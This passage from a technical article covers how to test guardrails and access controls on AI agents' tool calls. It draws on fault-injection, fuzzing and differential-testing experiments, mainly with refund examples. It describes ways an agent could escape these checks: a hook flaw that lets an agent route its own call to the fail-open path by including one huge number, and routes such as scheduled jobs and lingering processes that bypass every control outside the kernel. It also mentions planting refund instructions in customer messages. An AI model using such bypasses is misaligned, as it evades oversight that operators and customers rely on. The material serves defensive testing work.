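| Database traffic delayed 50 ms each way | 2,321 | 209 | 149 | 316 |
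| Database traffic delayed 250 ms each way | 2,508 | 103 | 56 | 251 |
| Log storage full | 1,836 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision point killed three times | 352 | 1,232 | 4 | 833 |
| Policy engine killed | 2,835 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy engine frozen | 2,727 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Counter store killed | 1,645 | 0 | 0 | 1,092 |
| Counter store frozen | 1,636 | 0 | 0 | 1,090 |

The database rows show how a hang differs from a crash. When Shaw killed the database, every request eventually got a decision or a refusal. Freezing it left 36 requests with neither after ten seconds, and 31 of those were still logged because the database finished the work when it resumed. If the stalled operation had been a payment, the money could have moved after the customer-service agent gave up and reported a failure.

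A slow database was almost as bad as an unavailable one. With 50 milliseconds of delay added in each direction, only 173 of the 1,415 requests the fail-closed role sent during the fault got a decision. Writing each log entry takes several exchanges with the database and blocks other entries for the same customer until it finishes, so a queue forms and most requests in it time out.

When the counter store failed, Oathpost refused most calls from the fail-closed role but decided most calls from the observing role without the counters. Those decisions made up nearly half of the late ones.

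A late or undelivered decision leaves an entry in the log for a call that may never have run. Shaw warns auditors to read the log as a list of decisions, not actions. The client could send its deadline with the request so that the decision point can refuse once the time is up, but Shaw had not yet tested this remedy.

### Seven decisions that vanished

A checking program that finds no missing decisions might be unable to detect them. To rule this out, Shaw ran a positive control, a deliberately weakened system on which the check must report a failure. Shaw set the database to confirm each entry before saving it to disk, then killed the database as before.

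Over five runs, the checking program found seven decisions that clients had received but the log no longer contained, with at least one in every run. Every chain still passed verification, so an operator who relied on that check would have seen nothing wrong, even though an agent might have paid a refund based on one of the missing decisions. With the normal setting, five runs of the same crash lost nothing.

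The positive control covers only missing decisions. Shaw didn't plant a broken chain, duplicate entries or entries without a request to see whether the checks for those also work.

### From the decision to the tool

The runs described so far recorded the decision point's responses but not whether a tool ran. Shaw therefore repeated three of the faults, killing the database, the decision point or the counter store, and also did runs with everything left running. In these runs, Oathpost's real client library was wrapped around a tool that logged each time it ran. The library made 17,810 calls in total.

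The library refused 364 calls by the fail-closed role, all during the runs with faults. No call by that role ran without a recorded ALLOW. All of the observing role's calls ran. The library let 103 of them run without any decision and wrote a "gap marker" for each, a local record that the call had gone ahead unchecked. Another 65 had both a gap marker and a decision, because the decision arrived after the library had stopped waiting.

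These results are good evidence that Oathpost fails closed under the three faults once an operator has changed its fail-open default. But five runs per fault are too few to estimate how often a rare failure would occur.

Shaw's fail-closed role made only permitted calls, so Oathpost never had to enforce a DENY during a fault. The experiment shows that the library refuses when no answer comes, but it doesn't rule out a fault turning a denial into permission. A simple extension would be to include forbidden refunds and check that none of them runs.

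Shaw ran every test on one Windows laptop, introducing one fault at a time. Shaw stopped processes but didn't cut the power, and didn't test several decision points working together or a crash of the client. Shaw built both Oathpost and the program that checked it. The stored results are public, so others can recompute the counts, but they need Oathpost's source code to repeat the experiments, and Shaw had not yet released it.

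### Actions that stopped halfway

A control can refuse an action only before it starts. If a refund goes through but the reply is lost, He and Yu's gateway leaves the case for a person to sort out. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) tested how much of this work a program can do by itself.

An action is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Xu's full system gives every action a fixed identifier, which the target system uses to recognise repeats. It also records each action in a ledger before starting it. After a crash, it checks with the target whether the action took place, a step called reconciliation. Xu compared this system with simpler ones and with versions that each lacked one part, using ten kinds of fault and 7,513 trials on each of two computers. The target kept its own record of what had happened.

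| Part missing | Without it | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of invalid permissions | 100 of 100 unauthorised actions ran | 0 of 100 |
| Protection against repeats | 117 of 200 actions ran more than once | 0 of 200 |
| Ledger and related parts | 200 of 300 recoveries succeeded | 300 of 300 |
| Reconciliation | 100 of 100 outcomes stayed unknown | 0 of 100 |

The version without reconciliation never repeated an action, but whenever it crashed between an action and its confirmation, it could not determine whether the action had happened. A company using it for refunds could rule out double payments but might not know whether it had paid some customers.

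The type of action also mattered. In a later experiment with lost or delayed replies, the simpler systems repeated 66 of 100 actions. The other 34 were all changes that the target accepts only from a particular starting state, so a second attempt fails. Similarly, a payment system that refunds an order only if its status is "not refunded" won't refund it twice, even if the agent tries again.

Xu's full system marks an action as complete only after saving evidence of it. When Xu made that save fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. The system saves the evidence after contacting the target, so an action may already have taken place when the save fails. Oathpost writes its record before the action, so a failed write stops the action, but the record can't show whether the action ran. An operator who wants failed writes to stop actions, and also wants to know whether each action ran, needs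 one record before the action and another after it.

These results come from one system on single machines, and Xu built both the target and every version tested. The trials reuse 96 stored model replies containing only 42 different proposed actions, so they are far from thousands of independent cases. Some comparisons are one-sided because the simplest versions had no means of recovery. The comparison with the version that lacked reconciliation is more informative, since that version kept the ledger and the protection against repeats.

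### The measured price

Xu's measurements suggest that refusing adds little overhead, while keeping durable records adds a lot. On Windows, the system that failed open completed 20.6 actions per second, and the simplest one that failed closed completed 21.5. On Linux, both completed about 319. Adding a durable log roughly halved the rate, and the full system ran at about a seventh of the original rate.

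Shaw's costs also come mainly from record-keeping. A single customer's agents could get a median of 58.5 decisions per second while 99% of the answers arrived within half a second. The five repetitions ranged from 19.4 to 63.9. Each new log entry locks that customer's chain for about 13 milliseconds, which sets a ceiling:

$$\frac{1}{0.013\ \text{seconds}} \approx 77\ \text{entries per second}$$

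Waiting for the disk accounts for only about 2.5 of the 13 milliseconds. Computation and exchanges with the database take up most of the rest. With the unsafe setting from the positive control, the median rose only to 59.6 decisions per second, an increase well within the variation between runs. An operator who chose that setting for speed would have gained almost nothing and risked losing decisions.

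The limit applies to each customer separately, and four customers together got about three times as many decisions as one. A rate of 58.5 decisions per second is over five million a day, more than enough for most companies' refunds. It would be tight for a company with 600 agents that each made a tool call every ten seconds.

### The case for failing open

The larger cost of failing closed is the work that stops during an outage. A control that needs several services is available only when all of them are. If *a*ᵢ is the share of the time that service *i* works, and the services fail independently, the control works for this share of the time:

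$$A = a_1 \times a_2 \times \dots \times a_n$$

If a decision point, a database, a policy engine and a counter store each work 99.9% of the time, all four work at once about 99.6% of the time. The company pays no refunds for the remaining 35 hours or so a year.

The outage can also block its own repair. iximiuz Labs' training course *Lesson in Kubelings* describes how this happens in Kubernetes. When a webhook set to `Fail` becomes unreachable, the cluster rejects every change the webhook is supposed to check. If those include the changes needed to restart the webhook, nobody can restart it in the ordinary way. The lesson follows a real incident at the consulting company Jetstack. Egan's *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage* explains that a misconfigured policy check caused the outage while the company was upgrading a development cluster shared by many teams.

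When controls fail closed, anyone who can overload the decision point can stop every agent that depends on it. That is a real weakness, but the break-in through Duo shows the harm that failing open can do. If a refund control fails open, an attacker who brings it down can collect refunds instead of only interrupting them. For most actions that need a control, an interruption does less damage than letting an attacker carry them out.

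A stronger argument is that operators may permanently disable a control that blocks work too often, and it would then protect less than one that failed open for a few minutes a year. Neither Shaw nor Xu measured how often operators do this. In the Kubernetes lesson, the "fastest safe fix" is to switch the webhook to fail open, and the alternative is to delete it if nobody owns it. Switching it is sensible under pressure to restore service, but somebody has to remember to switch it back.

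Stopping can also do harm when an agent is halfway through a task. Suppose an agent moving a customer to a different flight cancels the old booking, and the decision point goes down before the agent can make the new one. Failing closed leaves the customer with no seat. The airline could avoid this by having the agent reserve the new seat before cancelling the old one, or by having the control check both steps before the first begins. Such fixes depend on the task, and somebody has to think of them in advance.

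### Settings for each kind of action

These arguments all allow different answers for different tool calls. Looking up an order's delivery date during an outage risks little, while a refund may be impossible to recover. Shaw describes Tracekit, a logging system for agents that sorts tools into classes. If the service that signs its records is unreachable, Tracekit blocks tools in the closed class and lets those in the open class run, noting the gap afterwards. Oathpost has a setting for each role, which can be stricter than the organisation's default but not looser. Roles are coarser than tools, since one customer-service agent may both look up orders and pay refunds.

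Separate settings for each class of action give an attacker less to gain from an outage and operators less reason to disable the whole control. They also require more testing. Somebody has to specify what each class should do during each kind of fault, and the tester has to try both a tool that should stop and one that should continue. A tool wrongly placed in a class that continues will fail open even when the control works as configured.

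If some calls run unchecked, the operator should be able to find them later. Envoy counts the requests it lets through after an error, which can trigger an alarm but doesn't identify the requests. The Oathpost library identifies each unchecked call with a gap marker, which it saves to disk before the tool runs, so a crash immediately afterwards shouldn't erase it. Neither kind of record can reverse a wrongly paid refund, so gap markers suit actions that the company can undo. A tester should confirm that every unchecked call left a marker.

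Redundancy reduces the number of outages. Thalassa Cloud, a hosting company, advises customers to run several copies of a Kubernetes webhook, spread requests among them and prevent maintenance from stopping all of them at once. It recommends `Ignore` only if a customer can't guarantee the webhook will be available. It also suggests replacing webhooks with rules that Kubernetes evaluates itself, which removes the dependency.

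In the example with four services, a second copy of each would cut the expected downtime from 35 hours a year to about two minutes if the copies failed independently, but they often fail together. Two copies of a policy engine that load the same broken policy will both fail, and a second copy of Jetstack's misconfigured webhook would have been misconfigured too. A tester should therefore shut down one copy to check that refunds continue, then shut down all of them to check that refunds stop.

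## Fuzzing and comparing implementations

Each negative test described so far targets a mistake that somebody anticipated, such as accepting a blank password or accepting the same approval twice. Fuzzing can find unanticipated mistakes by using a program to generate thousands of abnormal inputs and feed them to the control. However, most random inputs never reach the code that matters, and nobody can check thousands of responses by hand.

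### Getting past the parser

A string of random characters is a poor test of a refund control, because the control can't parse it and refuses before running the code that compares amounts or looks up approvals. To reach that code, an input has to resemble a refund request and be wrong in a less obvious way.

One fuzzing method, mutation, changes parts of valid requests. The schema fuzzer in *EVSEFuzz* (2026), a tool for testing protocol implementations, leaves out required fields, adds unsupported ones and repeats a field with different values. Repetition is worth trying on a refund control because if a request gives the amount as 45 dollars and then as 450, the decision point might read one figure and the payment system the other. Mutation takes little preparation, but it rarely produces features absent from the original requests.

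A tester can write a grammar, a formal description of what a request may contain, and have a program build requests from it. This produces combinations that never occur in practice. But because every generated request follows the grammar, the method misses mistakes in handling malformed requests.

A third approach is to send valid messages in the wrong order. *Language-Based Protocol Testing* (2025) points out that whether a message is valid depends on both its syntax and the state of the conversation, and combines grammars with a model of those states. Random messages rarely get far into a conversation, so *EVSEFuzz* lets the tester supply opening messages, such as a login, to send before the fuzzing starts. For a refund control, the opening messages would include a genuine credential, because otherwise the credential check would stop every generated request.

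### Deciding which answers are wrong

A program can easily detect a crash, but a wrongly paid refund is harder to detect because it looks like any other refund. *AutoCedar* (2026), which describes a system for writing access policies, gives the example of one user reading another's record. A fuzzer can't easily detect this, because it is a defect only relative to a policy that isn't written in the code.

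*Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* (2026) discusses the same problem for web services. A rule that users may not access each other's data would raise many false alarms, because administrators are often allowed to. A formal statement of who may do what could serve as the oracle, the rule that decides whether an outcome was correct, but the researchers knew of no widely used format for such statements.

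Someone testing refund controls can partly avoid this problem by turning on the stop switch before fuzzing. The control should then refuse every request, however the fuzzer has changed it, so any payment in the ledger is a failure. Starting from an unapproved 450-dollar refund is less reliable, because a mutation might turn 450 into 45, which the policy allows. With the stop switch on, though, the fuzzer never reaches the code for amounts and approvals if the control checks the switch first.

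Differential testing offers another oracle. The tester gives the same input to several implementations that should behave alike and investigates wherever they disagree.

### Eight million certificates

Brubaker, Jana and colleagues (2014), in *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*, applied differential testing to software that checks website certificates. The test collections that came with six of the libraries held between 9 and 64 certificates each, which differed in only a few fields. The team produced far more:

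1. They scanned the internet and collected 243,246 real certificates.
2. They assembled new certificates, taking most fields from randomly chosen real ones. They also added up to ten extensions, which are optional fields that state, for example, what a certificate may be used for.
3. They replaced some extension values with random data that still followed the grammar for certificates.
4. They signed the results with test authorities that every library had been set to trust, so that the libraries wouldn't stop at a bad signature.
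5. They presented each certificate to all the libraries and recorded the answers.

After testing 8,127,600 certificates, the team found 208 distinct patterns of disagreement and traced them to 15 root causes. Most of these flaws would not have shown up with any certificate in the original collection.

The MatrixSSL library skipped the check on whether a certificate's holder may issue other certificates if the certificate used an older format, which has no field for that permission. Anyone with a valid certificate in the old format could issue fake ones for any website. This resembles the refund program that checked an approval's status only if the request had a status field. GnuTLS had a similar flaw, caused by a mismatch between two settings.

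The method missed another flaw in GnuTLS, which made the library treat certain errors as successful verification. Only a malformed certificate triggers that flaw, and the method generated only certificates that followed the grammar.

A disagreement also doesn't show which implementation is wrong. In one case, an issuer's certificate barred it from appointing further intermediate issuers. The standard allows one last certificate after it, even if that certificate's holder is also an issuer. Most libraries rejected such a chain. MatrixSSL accepted it because it ignored the limit. Only GnuTLS applied the standard correctly, and a majority vote would have marked it as faulty.

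Brubaker and colleagues also compared the reasons given for refusals. When a certificate had both expired and come from an untrusted issuer, the library NSS reported only that it had expired. Safari and Chrome on Linux showed users this milder warning, which people often click through. A control that asks a person to approve a refund could mislead them in the same way, by mentioning that the request is a day late but not that the agent's credential is invalid.

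### Two safe sequences and an unsafe mixture

Suppose a small refund takes two steps, "check the amount" and "pay from the small-refunds account", and a large one takes "record the approval" and "pay from the main account". To reuse code, a programmer lets the program accept either first step followed by either payment. Both procedures still work, but the program now also accepts an unintended third, in which it checks the amount and then pays from the main account. The code for that payment doesn't check for an approval, because in the original procedure one was always recorded first.

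*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) examines TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections, for mistakes like this. TLS allows many message sequences, depending on how the two sides exchange keys and identify themselves. The standard describes these sequences but leaves each programmer to combine them, as the paper's 2017 version explains.

Let *V* contain every permitted sequence and every beginning of one. The team tested sequences that go wrong only at the last message. If *σ* is the part before it and *m* is the last message, then:

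$$\sigma \in V \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma;m \notin V$$

A correct program accepts *σ* and refuses *m*. There are too many such sequences to try them all, so the team generated a selection with three rules:

- Skip: leave out a required message.
- Hop: start one permitted sequence and continue with a message from another.
- Repeat: send an earlier message again where it doesn't belong.

The table shows how many of these sequences exposed a mistake in each library. The team didn't test NSS or Apple's Secure Transport as servers.

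| Library | As client | As server |
|---|---|---|
| GnuTLS 3.3.9 | 0 of 83 | 2 of 94 |
| OpenSSL 1.0.1j | 3 of 83 | 6 of 94 |
| Secure Transport | 3 of 83 | not tested |
| NSS | 9 of 83 | not tested |
| Java | 6 of 71 | 46 of 94 |
| CyaSSL | 19 of 41 | 20 of 47 |
| Mono | 32 of 35 | 34 of 38 |

Java's server did badly partly because its condition for refusing a message used "and" where it needed "or". Many of the mistakes were harmless, but some were severe. Java and CyaSSL clients let a server skip the messages that prove its identity, so an attacker on the network could impersonate any website.

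The tests counted a message as accepted unless the library sent an alert. CyaSSL and Secure Transport often closed the connection without sending one, so the team had to remove the resulting false alarms.

### Mapping the sequences that a program accepts

de Ruiter and Poll (2015), in *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations*, did without a list of permitted sequences. Their software sent messages in many orders, observed the replies and worked out a map of the states that the program could be in. The researchers then inspected the map for unnecessary states and for extra routes to the point where the two sides exchange data.

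In "Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations", de Ruiter and Poll mapped nine TLS implementations and found new flaws in three. Mapping each one took between six minutes and more than eight hours. The map of Java's server showed two routes to exchanging data. In one, the client skipped the message that switches on encryption, and the server then accepted unencrypted data. Beurdouche and colleagues found the same flaw independently, and Oracle fixed it in January 2015.

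The maps also show whether a program is getting simpler. OpenSSL's map had 16 states in version 1.0.1g and 7 in version 1.0.2, while the simplest libraries had 6. A company could map its refund control this way and look for any route to a payment that doesn't pass through a decision.

These tests used only well-formed messages, so they don't find parsing mistakes. The method also assumes a limit on the number of hidden states. De Ruiter and Poll give the example of a backdoor that opens after the same message has arrived 100 times, which their tests would miss. The tests would probably also miss a refund control that stopped enforcing its daily cap after the hundredth request.

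Researchers still use this approach. *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines* (Maehren, Erinola et al., 2025) reports that it has repeatedly found vulnerabilities in open-source TLS software. *Extending Puffin and Dolev-Yao Based Fuzzing to MbedTLS* (Lenaerts, 2026) applies a newer fuzzer that looks for mistakes in both protocol logic and memory handling.

Beurdouche and colleagues also wrote new code to manage the order of messages in OpenSSL and proved that the code follows their specification. Such a proof covers every sequence of messages, including those no tester tried, but it applies only to that code and that specification.

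### Error handlers that nobody had run

Abnormal requests rarely reach the code that handles errors such as a failed database write. Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) showed how much can go wrong in such code in *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, a study of 198 randomly sampled failures in five widely used systems for storing and processing data on many computers. Of these failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that all or most users lost access or data.

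In 44 of the 48, or 92%, the software had detected a survivable error and then handled it badly. The team divided these cases by how hard the mistake would have been to find:

| Mistake in handling the error | Share of catastrophic failures |
|---|---|
| Ignored the error or only logged it | 25% |
| Shut down the whole system after catching too broad a range of errors | 8% |
| Left a note to finish the code later | 2% |
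| Wrong in a way that any test running the code would expose | 23% |
| More complex | 34% |

Simple checks would have caught every group but the last, a total of 58% of the catastrophic failures. In one case, the handler logged a message and contained the comment "TODO". When the error occurred, jobs hung on a cluster of 4,000 machines.

Most of the 198 failures required more than one event, usually in a particular order, so injecting faults at random could easily miss them. Yuan and colleagues recommend working backwards from each error handler to a test that makes it run. This is often practical because a small automated test could reproduce 77% of the failures.

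The percentages don't apply directly to agents' controls. The 58% comes from a small sample of catastrophic failures and could be off by about 14 points either way, and the study concerned outages and lost data, not security. It also provides little evidence of how often error handlers work correctly. But the recommendation suits a refund control, where an error handler that only writes a log message can let the payment go ahead. For each handler, a tester can request a forbidden refund, force the error and check the ledger.

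### One policy at four enforcement points

The study in which Shaw found that Oathpost's hook mishandled very large numbers is an example of differential testing for an agent's control. Oathpost can intercept a tool call in four places:

- a client library that wraps each tool inside the agent's own program;
- a gateway in front of a server that offers tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools;
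- a proxy on the agent's network connection;
- a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call.

All four consult the same decision point, so an operator would expect one policy to have the same effect everywhere. Shaw took the client library as the standard. If *E*ₘ is the set of test cases that enforcement point *m* can pass on without changing their meaning, the requirement is:

$$\mathrm{out}_m(c) = \mathrm{out}_{\text{library}}(c) \quad \text{for every } c \in E_m$$

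The outcome includes the decision, what happened to the call, the result of each rule and any changes to the arguments. The test software also recorded the query that reached the decision point, the log entry and whether the tool ran.

Oathpost's test suite supplied 186 cases. Shaw generated another 1,360 by combining the policy's rules with values that programs often interpret differently, such as huge numbers, text in place of a number, look-alike characters and unusual spellings of network addresses. The generated cases had no expected answers, so the implementations were only required to agree with each other.

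| Enforcement point | Cases compared with the library | Different outcomes | No decision | Could not carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP gateway | 345 | 0 | 0 | 1,195 |
| Proxy | 1,173 | 0 | 0 | 367 |
| Hook | 347 | 0 | 5 | 1,188 |

All 1,865 comparisons matched, and repeated runs gave the same results. The five cases without a decision were the ones with very large numbers. Before consulting the decision point, the hook measured the input's size by writing it out in a standard format that accepts whole numbers only up to 2⁵³ − 1, about nine quadrillion. Larger numbers caused an error, which the hook treated as meaning that the input was too long. This relied on the assumption that the decision point would refuse the input too, but the decision point could read these numbers.

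The agent chooses the arguments, so it could send its own call down the fail-open path by including one large number. Shaw demonstrated this without a real coding agent, using only the hook. Whether the call would then run depends on the coding agent's own permission checks. None of the handwritten cases contained a number that large. Shaw advises testers to look first at checks that run before the decision point, because each relies on assumptions about what the decision point accepts.

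The agreement is limited because the gateway and the hook each carried fewer than a quarter of the 1,540 cases that the decision point could evaluate. Some of these gaps are real limits. For example, an HTTP request has no field for a chain of delegated authority. But most come from the way Shaw's test software drives the gateway and the hook. The suite reports each gap with a reason and never counts it as agreement.

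### Ten deliberate faults

To find out what the suite can detect, Shaw introduced ten types of fault, one at a time, into each of the three enforcement points other than the library. The table shows how many cases the suite flagged out of those the fault could affect. The suite flagged nothing in a run without faults.

| Fault | MCP gateway | Proxy | Hook | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets a denied call through | 45 of 45 | 79 of 79 | 46 of 46 | 100% |
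| Refuses an allowed call | 87 of 87 | 131 of 131 | 88 of 88 | 100% |
| Drops the arguments from the query | 72 of 72 | 72 of 72 | 73 of 73 | 100% |
| Drops the destination from the query | not applicable | 131 of 131 | not applicable | 100% |
| Reports the opposite decision | 87 of 87 | 131 of 131 | 88 of 88 | 100% |
| Reports the opposite result for one rule | 87 of 87 | 131 of 131 | 88 of 88 | 100% |
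| Leaves out a reason | 87 of 87 | 131 of 131 | 88 of 88 | 100% |
| Reports the wrong changes to the arguments | 87 of 87 | 131 of 131 | 88 of 88 | 100% |
| Misreports whether the call could proceed | 87 of 87 | 131 of 131 | 88 of 88 | 100% |
| Reports the wrong risk level | 87 of 87 | 131 of 131 | 88 of 88 | 100% |

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the faults come from the suite's own self-test, and the last six only alter a value that the suite compares.

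Comparing outcomes revealed dropped arguments in only 120 of 217 cases. In the other 97, the missing arguments didn't affect the outcome, and the suite detected the loss only because it also compared the query with what the caller had sent. Comparing the query with the caller's input also detected all 131 dropped destinations, while comparing outcomes detected 46. For example, a refund control could lose the currency from every request without any visible effect until somebody added a rule about currencies.

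Shaw also made 149 small changes to the source code of the enforcement points, and the suite's own cases missed 73 of them. Some of those 73 were harmless, and others were in code that the tests never ran. But at least one matters, because the suite's own cases would still pass if the gateway or the proxy stopped forwarding the field that records on whose authority a call is made. Some of the generated cases caught this.

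### Mistakes that every implementation shares

Differential testing misses a mistake that every implementation makes, because their outputs still agree. Brubaker and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and Shaw's experiments give some idea of its size. Oathpost in effect applies differential testing to every live request, because its two policy engines must agree before it returns a decision.

Shaw made 350 small changes to the engines and the code they share, and 343 gave usable results. In 228 of those (66%), the engines disagreed on at least one case, so Oathpost would have refused such requests. In five, all in shared code, both engines changed their answers in the same way, and only an expected answer written by a person revealed the mistake. No test detected another 86 changes, though some of them don't affect behaviour.

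The suite's own cases caught 243 of the changes to the engines, and adding all 1,360 generated cases raised that to only 249. The generated cases were much more useful for testing the enforcement points, where they revealed the fault in the hook.

Expected answers can contain the same mistake as the code. An Oathpost policy can restrict a role to a list of permitted destinations. If a call reaches the decision point without a destination, the rule counts as "not applicable" and doesn't stop the call. The library, the gateway and the hook all behave this way, and two of the suite's handwritten cases require it. An operator who uses such a list with a gateway that doesn't supply destinations gets no protection from it, although every test passes. The log does show that the rule didn't apply. A tester can find this problem, like that of the e-mail rule in NOMOS that looked for the wrong argument,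 by checking that the rule blocks a forbidden call at each enforcement point.

Testing against a more independent standard reduces the risk of shared mistakes. Shaw notes that the developers of Cedar, an access policy language, send random requests to both their engine and a separate model written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A mistake in the engine's code is unlikely to appear in the model too, though both could contain the same misunderstanding of what Cedar should do. For agent software, *MCPGuard* (2026) looks for places where MCP development kits don't follow the protocol.

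A tester can also compare how a single control responds to the same operation with and without permission. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) evaluates whether guardrails honour authorisation, and its title describes the comparison made in the earlier test, which removes the approval from a valid 450-dollar refund. If the control allows the refund both with and without the approval, it is ignoring the approval, even if every other implementation does the same.

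## Judging whether a test has shown anything

Software can report an error and carry on, as free5GC's handler did. So if a tester requests a 450-dollar refund without an approval and gets an error back, the refund may still have gone through.

### Looking at the target

The oracle for a negative test should examine the target of the action, such as the payment ledger for a refund, the file's contents for an edit, or the mail server's record of sent messages for an e-mail.

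*OpenAgenet* (Jinliang Xu, 2026) describes an infrastructure for registering AI agents and tools, publishing descriptions of them and helping other agents find them. For each rejection that a tester must observe, the specification also lists a side effect that must not occur.

| Bad request | Rejection to observe | Side effect that must not occur |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid identifier or missing structure | an error about the format or field | a new registration or index entry |
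| Wrong or unauthorised signature | an authorisation failure | an overwritten valid resource |
| Expired or revoked credential | an "invalid" status | a valid proof of publication |
| Wrong fingerprint of the data, or a malicious address | an integrity or policy failure | an advance of the cursor, which marks the updates already processed |
| Duplicate or old version | a recognised repeat or a version conflict | an erroneous new version |

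The tester must also search the logs for leaked secrets and query the system again afterwards. For the refund without an approval, the equivalent would be checking that the ledger has no new entry, that no other customer's approval has been used up, and that nobody has told the customer to expect money.

The oracle shouldn't rely on the control's own log. If a bug runs the call after the control has recorded a denial, the log will still show a denial. It also shouldn't check the ledger too early, because a payment can wait in a queue and appear a minute after the refusal. For this kind of work, Jinliang Xu has the tester wait for a definite state, such as the cursor reaching a certain position, instead of pausing for a fixed time.

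### When the control never had to refuse

If no money moved, the control may still have had nothing to do with it.

| Why no money moved | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The agent never attempted the refund | the enforcement point received no call |
| The model declined to help | the model's reply is a refusal, and no call followed |
| The fault never took effect | the component that should have failed kept working |
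| The control refused for an unrelated reason, such as a mistyped order number | the reason given for the refusal, or a valid refund with the same order number that also fails |

Suppose a tester plants an instruction to issue a refund in 100 customer messages, and no refund goes out. If the model ignored the instruction 97 times, the control handled only three forbidden requests. The test shows that the model usually ignores this instruction, but the company may replace that model next month and keep the control.

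A tester can avoid this problem by taking the model out of the test. Song Xu recorded the models' replies once and replayed them to every version of the system, so each version received the same proposed actions.

A test that injects a fault also needs proof that the fault took effect. In the first round of those experiments, 522 trials on each computer lacked that proof, including all 500 trials with lost or delayed replies. Song Xu classed the 522 as unknown and reran the lost-reply trials with software that recorded a receipt for each fault. On Linux, receipts confirmed that the fault took effect in all 500. Jinliang Xu's program for scoring OpenAgenet's tests follows a similar rule. If the test environment lacks something the test needs, the program records "ENVIRONMENT_UNMET", never a pass, and it counts missing evidence as a failure.

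When an action is refused for an unrelated reason, a tester can easily credit the wrong component. In Song Xu's trials with lost replies, the target itself rejected second attempts at some actions. A tester who had tried only those actions would have wrongly concluded that even the simplest system prevents repeats.

### The right fault in the wrong circumstances

A fault can take effect without creating the situation the tester wants to study. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in tests where a tool gives an agent false information and the tester checks whether the agent relies on it. Such a test can show that the agent trusts a tool despite contrary evidence only if the agent saw that evidence before it first used the false information.

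The team ran five models on shop and airline tasks from τ-bench. Each model faced a fault only on tasks it had first solved without one. The fault took effect in 1,189 of the 1,191 runs. One fault made the airline's tool report that it had changed a booking when it hadn't. The agent could discover this by reading the booking again.

In the main set of 141 runs with this fault, the agent relied on the false report in 101. The evidence had reached it in time in only 17 of those:

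| When the agent saw the unchanged booking | Runs that relied on the false report |
|---|---|
| Before first using the report | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

One model relied on the report in all 30 of its runs without ever seeing the booking first. Its 100% rate shows that the false information spread, but not how the model treats contrary evidence. In a separate comparison, removing a small interface cue to read the booking again reduced the number of runs with timely evidence from 54 of 115 to none.

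A run can support the claim that a control refuses forbidden refunds while its database is down only if a forbidden refund reached the control during the outage. Shaw's runs don't support this claim because the fail-closed role made no forbidden calls.

He and colleagues also tested automated oracles against human judgments of 120 runs with faults. One oracle checked for violations of rules that the team had derived from normal database states. It raised no alarms in 40 runs without a fault, but it raised an alarm in 29 of the 32 faulted runs in which the agent had not relied on the false information. It was detecting the fault rather than the agent's mistake. An oracle for a refund control could go wrong in the same way if it reported a failure whenever the database went down, whether or not a refund was paid.

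An agent that later corrects itself hasn't necessarily undone the harm. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent no longer endorsed the false report at the end. He et al. point out that this doesn't show that the harm was repaired, which would require evidence about the state of the outside system.

### A bypassed guardrail in the telemetry

Companies often monitor agents through telemetry, a record of each step with its timing, inputs and outputs. If control failures were visible in telemetry, a tester could find them without checking every target. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to find failures this way in five applications, each made up of several agents. They produced 25 records for each of ten faults and 25 without a fault. In one of the faults, a bypassed guardrail returned "pass" for a request it should have blocked.

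After the team removed all signs of the injection from the records, five language models read them and ranked the most likely faults. When a tool had failed with an error, every model included the right fault in its top three guesses in at least 23 of 25 cases. When the guardrail had been bypassed, no model did so in more than one of 25 cases, and the models usually concluded that nothing was wrong.

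The team then gave some of the models a second record, from a fault-free run with the same input. This helped them detect several faults, and one model's success rate at detecting an oversized response rose by 55 percentage points. The second record didn't help with the bypassed guardrail, because a working guardrail also returns "pass" for a harmless request, so the two records look alike.

Four of the five models were small. A stronger model that also had the policy might do better, since it could check the request against the policy directly. But a "pass" in the log shows only what the guardrail returned. A tester should therefore use a request that the policy clearly forbids, so that any "pass" is wrong, and then check the target.

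Zhang and colleagues checked that their faults had left traces by comparing each faulty record with its fault-free counterpart. Where the expected sign was missing, they corrected the injection software instead of dropping the case. Some faults were still hard to see. For example, they added a delay of about 15 seconds to messages between agents, but the measured difference ranged from 26 seconds slower to 3 seconds faster because the agents' own working time varied so much.

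### Actions that never met the control

A control can refuse every forbidden call it receives while the agent acts by another route. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, measured how often this happens. Their software compares a control's decision records with what the kernel, the core of the operating system, observed on the same machine. It puts each action in one of three classes:

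- checked, if the action passed through the control;
- bypassed, if it took effect without passing through the control;
- prevented, if something other than the policy blocked it, such as a network filter.

A denial counts only if the kernel shows no trace of the action. Before each measurement, the control must also refuse one forbidden action and log the refusal, because a control that has started might not be enforcing anything yet.

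The workload was a fixed script of 15 actions, with no language model involved. Seven were tool calls and eight were direct actions, such as writing a file, starting a program or opening a network connection. The table compares two of the eight arrangements the team tested.

| Control | Checked | Bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own permission system plus a gateway | 7 tool calls | 8 direct actions |
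| ActPlane, a control in the kernel | 7 direct actions | 7 tool calls, 1 direct network message |

A test suite that sent only tool calls could pass completely under the first arrangement, even if an agent able to run its own code could still contact the payment system directly. That route needs its own negative test. Between them, the two controls missed only the one network message, though the team didn't run them together.

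Toyoda and colleagues also list 15 routes by which an agent can act and conclude that five avoid every control outside the kernel. These five include jobs left with a scheduler and programs that keep running after the tool call has returned. The experiments exercised only four of the 15 routes, so most of this conclusion rests on analysis. "Checked" also doesn't mean the decision was right. The kernel's record contains no message contents, so it could show a connection to the payment system, but the tester would still need the ledger to see whether the refund was for 45 dollars or 450.

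### Breaking the control on purpose

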